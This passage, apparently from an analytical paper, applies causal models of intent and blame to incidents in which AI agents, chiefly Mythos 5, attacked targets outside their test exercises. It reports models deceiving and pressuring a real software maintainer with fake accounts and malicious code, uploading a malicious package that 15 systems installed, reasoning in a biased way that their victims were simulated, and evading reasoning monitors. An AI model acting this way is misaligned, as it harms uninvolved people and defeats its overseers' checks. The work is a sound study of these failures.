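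UK AISI's choices were also causes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had also misconfigured the tasks, which left them with no apparent solution. The pressure on the maintainer required both Mythos 5's decision and the internet connection, so each passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

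Defaults can help rank these causes. Internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time, so it was normal in the sense of frequent. The lack of monitoring is harder to call normal. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that nobody should test without monitoring. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defends the experiment as reasonable practice but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. If we take that standard as the default, and if monitoring would have halted the run, the lack of monitoring is a better cause than the internet connection.

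### What the replays changed

During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used such a summary to replay the incident from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, with neutral ones. They then made as many as 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

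Mythos 5 continued the task from the edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access made up realistic responses to its commands. The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. In other replays they added an explicit prohibition or asked the model questions:

| Replay | What the researchers changed | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 edits to the summary | Evidence about who the maintainer was, what the exercise covered and whether the attack could work | Continued the attack in all samples, even with 16 edits |
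| 16 edits and a section headed "do not attack" | An explicit prohibition | Continued in 3 of 25 samples |
| A direct question instead of the next step | Whether the model was answering or acting | With about four edits or more, usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope |
| The same questions after every turn | How far the attack had gone | Said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated |
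| An instruction to investigate the maintainer | The task | Concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated |

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model continued in all 25 samples, but we can't rule out a small effect, because a model that stopped 11% of the time would continue in all 25 about one time in twenty. "Continued" includes preparing a further attack as well as attempting one.

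The 16 edits changed several variables together. Some concerned whether the maintainer was real, some concerned whether the exercise covered the project, and others stated that nothing in the target network used the project's software, so the attack could not reach the flag. If Mythos 5 had believed the edits about the network, it would have had no reason to attack even if it cared nothing about the maintainer. Suppose the flag is worth 10 to an agent and the effort of attacking subtracts 1. If the agent is indifferent to the harm, it will attack whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of success. So Mythos 5 may have doubted the summary, or it may have been carrying out a plan without reconsidering it.

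The prohibition had a much larger effect, stopping the attack in 22 of the 25 runs. The 16 edits had already described the maintainer as real and out of scope, so the main addition was the order not to attack. Mythos 5 seems to have responded far more to whether someone had forbidden the attack than to whether it would hurt someone.

The point at which a replay starts also matters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of the original runs. The replays with all 16 edits began after it had chosen its target and started work, and it continued the attack in 100% of them. An auditor who wants to know whether the same information would have prevented the attack should edit a summary from before Mythos 5 chose the project.

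Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the edited summaries on other models. Even when a model stopped, it usually left its earlier actions against the maintainer in place. Withdrawing them would have taken very little effort, so stopping is only weak evidence that a model cared about the maintainer.

### How common the behavior is

A larger evaluation varied the model and the scenario. An automated system generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which began after several failed attempts at the flag. Eight models took part, and the researchers recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise:

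| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

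Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognizing a test. Anthropic has some evidence that they are better behaved, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation.

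### Undeterred by the harm, or in need of it?

In the first replay, an agent that doesn't care about a harm will behave the same way as an agent that needs the harm, because neither has a reason to stop when it learns that the victim is real. If Mythos 5 believed the edits, the result shows that the harm to the maintainer did not deter it. The result doesn't show that the harm was a means, so it doesn't establish that Mythos 5 meant to harm the maintainer.

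To test for a means, an auditor has to change what the attack achieves. One replay would give Mythos 5 the flag at the start. Another would open a permitted route to the flag that was easier than the attack and didn't involve the maintainer. In a third, someone who had agreed to play the maintainer would offer to approve the code, so that the plan could go ahead with less effort and without hurting anyone. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do, assuming that each believes what it is told and that none of them dislikes the harm:

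| Replay | Harm is a side effect | Harm is a means to the flag | Harm is a goal in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer is real | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| The agent already has the flag | Stops | Stops | Attacks |
| An easier permitted route exists | Takes that route | Takes that route | Attacks |
| A willing stand-in will approve the code | Accepts the offer | Attacks the real maintainer | Attacks the real maintainer |

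The second and third replays would show whether Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer for the sake of the flag. Only the last replay distinguishes harm that the plan requires from harm that is a side effect.

The original tests may already contain something like the third replay. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, in some instances the agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for the intended solution. This seems to conflict with UK AISI's statement that the tasks had no apparent solution, unless the two concern different runs. Before choosing the reference set, an auditor needs to determine whether the agent knew of a permitted solution in each run. The flag explains the attack if Mythos 5 could only attack or give up, but if it knew an easier permitted solution, the flag doesn't explain why it chose the attack instead.

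### Three models and their verdicts

Suppose Mythos 5 can either attack or report that it found no permitted solution, and that it is certain the pressure will work. P is 1 if the maintainer gives in and approves the code, F is 1 if Mythos 5 gets the flag, and H is 1 if a real maintainer suffers harm. Getting the flag is worth 10, the harm −2 and the effort of attacking −1. We can then describe the attack with three rival models:

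- **Real, two variables.** Mythos 5's own model includes the fact that the maintainer is real, and the pressure and the harm are separate, with F = P and H = P.
- **Real, one variable.** Its model includes that fact, but a single variable covers both giving in and suffering harm.
- **Reality missing.** Its model contains only a character in an exercise, so there is no variable H.

Attacking gives 7 in the first two models and 9 in the third. For the counterfactual intent test, we calculate what reporting would give with each outcome held fixed:

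| Held fixed | Real, two variables | Real, one variable | Reality missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The maintainer gives in | 8 | 8 (includes the harm) | 10 |
| A real maintainer suffers harm | −2 | (same variable) | (no such variable) |
| Mythos 5 gets the flag | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The maintainer's giving in is sufficient in every column, so Mythos 5 intended it under all three models. The harm to a real person is a side effect in the first model, part of the means in the second and absent from the third. To defend the single variable, an auditor would have to argue that Mythos 5 couldn't imagine the maintainer approving the code without being harmed. That is doubtful, because Mythos 5 spent much of its reasoning on whether the people and services it was dealing with were staged.

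Mythos 5's plan depended on the false belief that the project was connected to the exercise. In a causal graph of the real situation, no arrow leads from the maintainer's approval to the flag. An auditor who used that graph would wrongly conclude that Mythos 5 could not have intended the approval as a way to get the flag.

Mythos 5 might also have been unsure whether the maintainer was real. Suppose it put the chance at 50%, and we use one variable for the pressure and the harm, with separate values for a character and a real person. Attacking then gives 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. Reporting gives 4 if we hold the variable fixed only in the contexts where the maintainer is real, 5 if we hold it fixed only where the maintainer is simulated, and 9 if we do both. Only 9 exceeds the 8 from attacking, so both kinds of context belong to the minimal set. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, Mythos 5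 therefore intentionally harms the maintainer in the contexts where the maintainer is real. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it does not, because they count only the best possible value as intended, and Mythos 5 would get 9 from pressing a character but only 7 from pressing a real person.

Blame depends less on the choice between the first two models. In both, the attack raises the chance that a real person faces the deception from 0 to 1, so the degree of blameworthiness is 1 if we ignore costs. In the third model, the degree is 0 given Mythos 5's own beliefs, but close to 1 given the beliefs it should have had. Mythos 5 could also be blamed for the compromise of the project, even though it never happened, but to a lower degree. If the pressure had a 20% chance of working, that degree would be at most 0.2.

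These are the verdicts side by side, assuming in the first two models that Mythos 5 was virtually certain of the harm:

| Question | Real, two variables | Real, one variable | Reality missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it intend to make the maintainer give in? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it intend to deceive the maintainer? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but as a character |
| Did it directly intend harm to a real person? | No | Yes | No |
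| Did it at least obliquely intend that harm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blame for deceiving a real person, by its own beliefs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blame for the same outcome, by the beliefs it should have had | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

The deception counts as intended because fake accounts put pressure on a maintainer only if the maintainer takes them for separate people. This supports part of Anthropic's verdict. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company described the behavior as severe overreach and dishonesty. Neither charge requires showing that Mythos 5 wanted or needed to hurt anyone.

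### A belief that depends on the goal

Mythos 5's best defense is the third model, since it described the maintainer as simulated. Its answers to the direct questions count against this defense, because they show that it could work out from the edits that the attack would harm a real person. It attacked anyway, although it may not have used that fact when deciding what to do.

The size of this gap depends on the question. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often answered yes in situations where they also attacked. Only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap when asked whether the maintainer was real.

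Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the designers must control the maintainer. This argument assumes that the solution was to attack the maintainer. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones.

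Its answers also changed in a convenient direction as the attack went on. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 of these runs. It judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only 1. New evidence therefore doesn't seem to explain the change.

If this interpretation is right, the agent's goal affects its belief about whether the maintainer is real. The intent test takes the agent's beliefs as given, so it would clear an agent that had adopted a belief because it suited its goal. To check for this, an auditor could add the belief to the model as an endogenous variable and change the goal in a replay. Mythos 5 would see the same evidence, but it could finish the new task only if the maintainer were real. If it then concluded that the maintainer was real, the goal would be influencing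 the belief.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the details of that training and relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which they couldn't verify. They also suggest that alignment training works less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. In that case, the mismatch between the model's answers and actions might not involve a biased belief.

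### Anthropic's four earlier incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the break-ins that the company had reported in July and a fourth that it found later. In all four, the instructions had wrongly ruled out internet access. UK AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose, so false instructions explain less of what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer. The models in the four incidents treated the reality of their targets differently:

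| Model | How it regarded the target | Evidence about its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong evidence against this | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet, until it realized its mistake | Stopped at that point, but continued in most replays |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Attacked much less after signs that nobody had authorized it |
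| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

The causal model that omits reality fits the internal research model best, at least until the research model realized its mistake. The research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, although Anthropic thinks it read the evidence in a biased way. This causal model clearly doesn't fit Opus 4.7, whose causal model needs a variable for whether the attack was authorized. The early Opus 4.6 raises a question about which actions belong in the reference set. If it had no way to stop, an auditor can't blame it for not stopping, though doing nothing may still have been an option.

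In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. If a single variable represents "some system installs the package", compromising the systems was a means of entering the database. If each system has its own variable, and Mythos 5 expected only one system's credentials to be useful, the other 14 compromises were side effects. This attack did not require persuading anyone, whereas the plan in the UK AISI test required a particular person to give in.

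Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught these incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An auditor who takes the variables from the agent's own account of events could make the same mistake.
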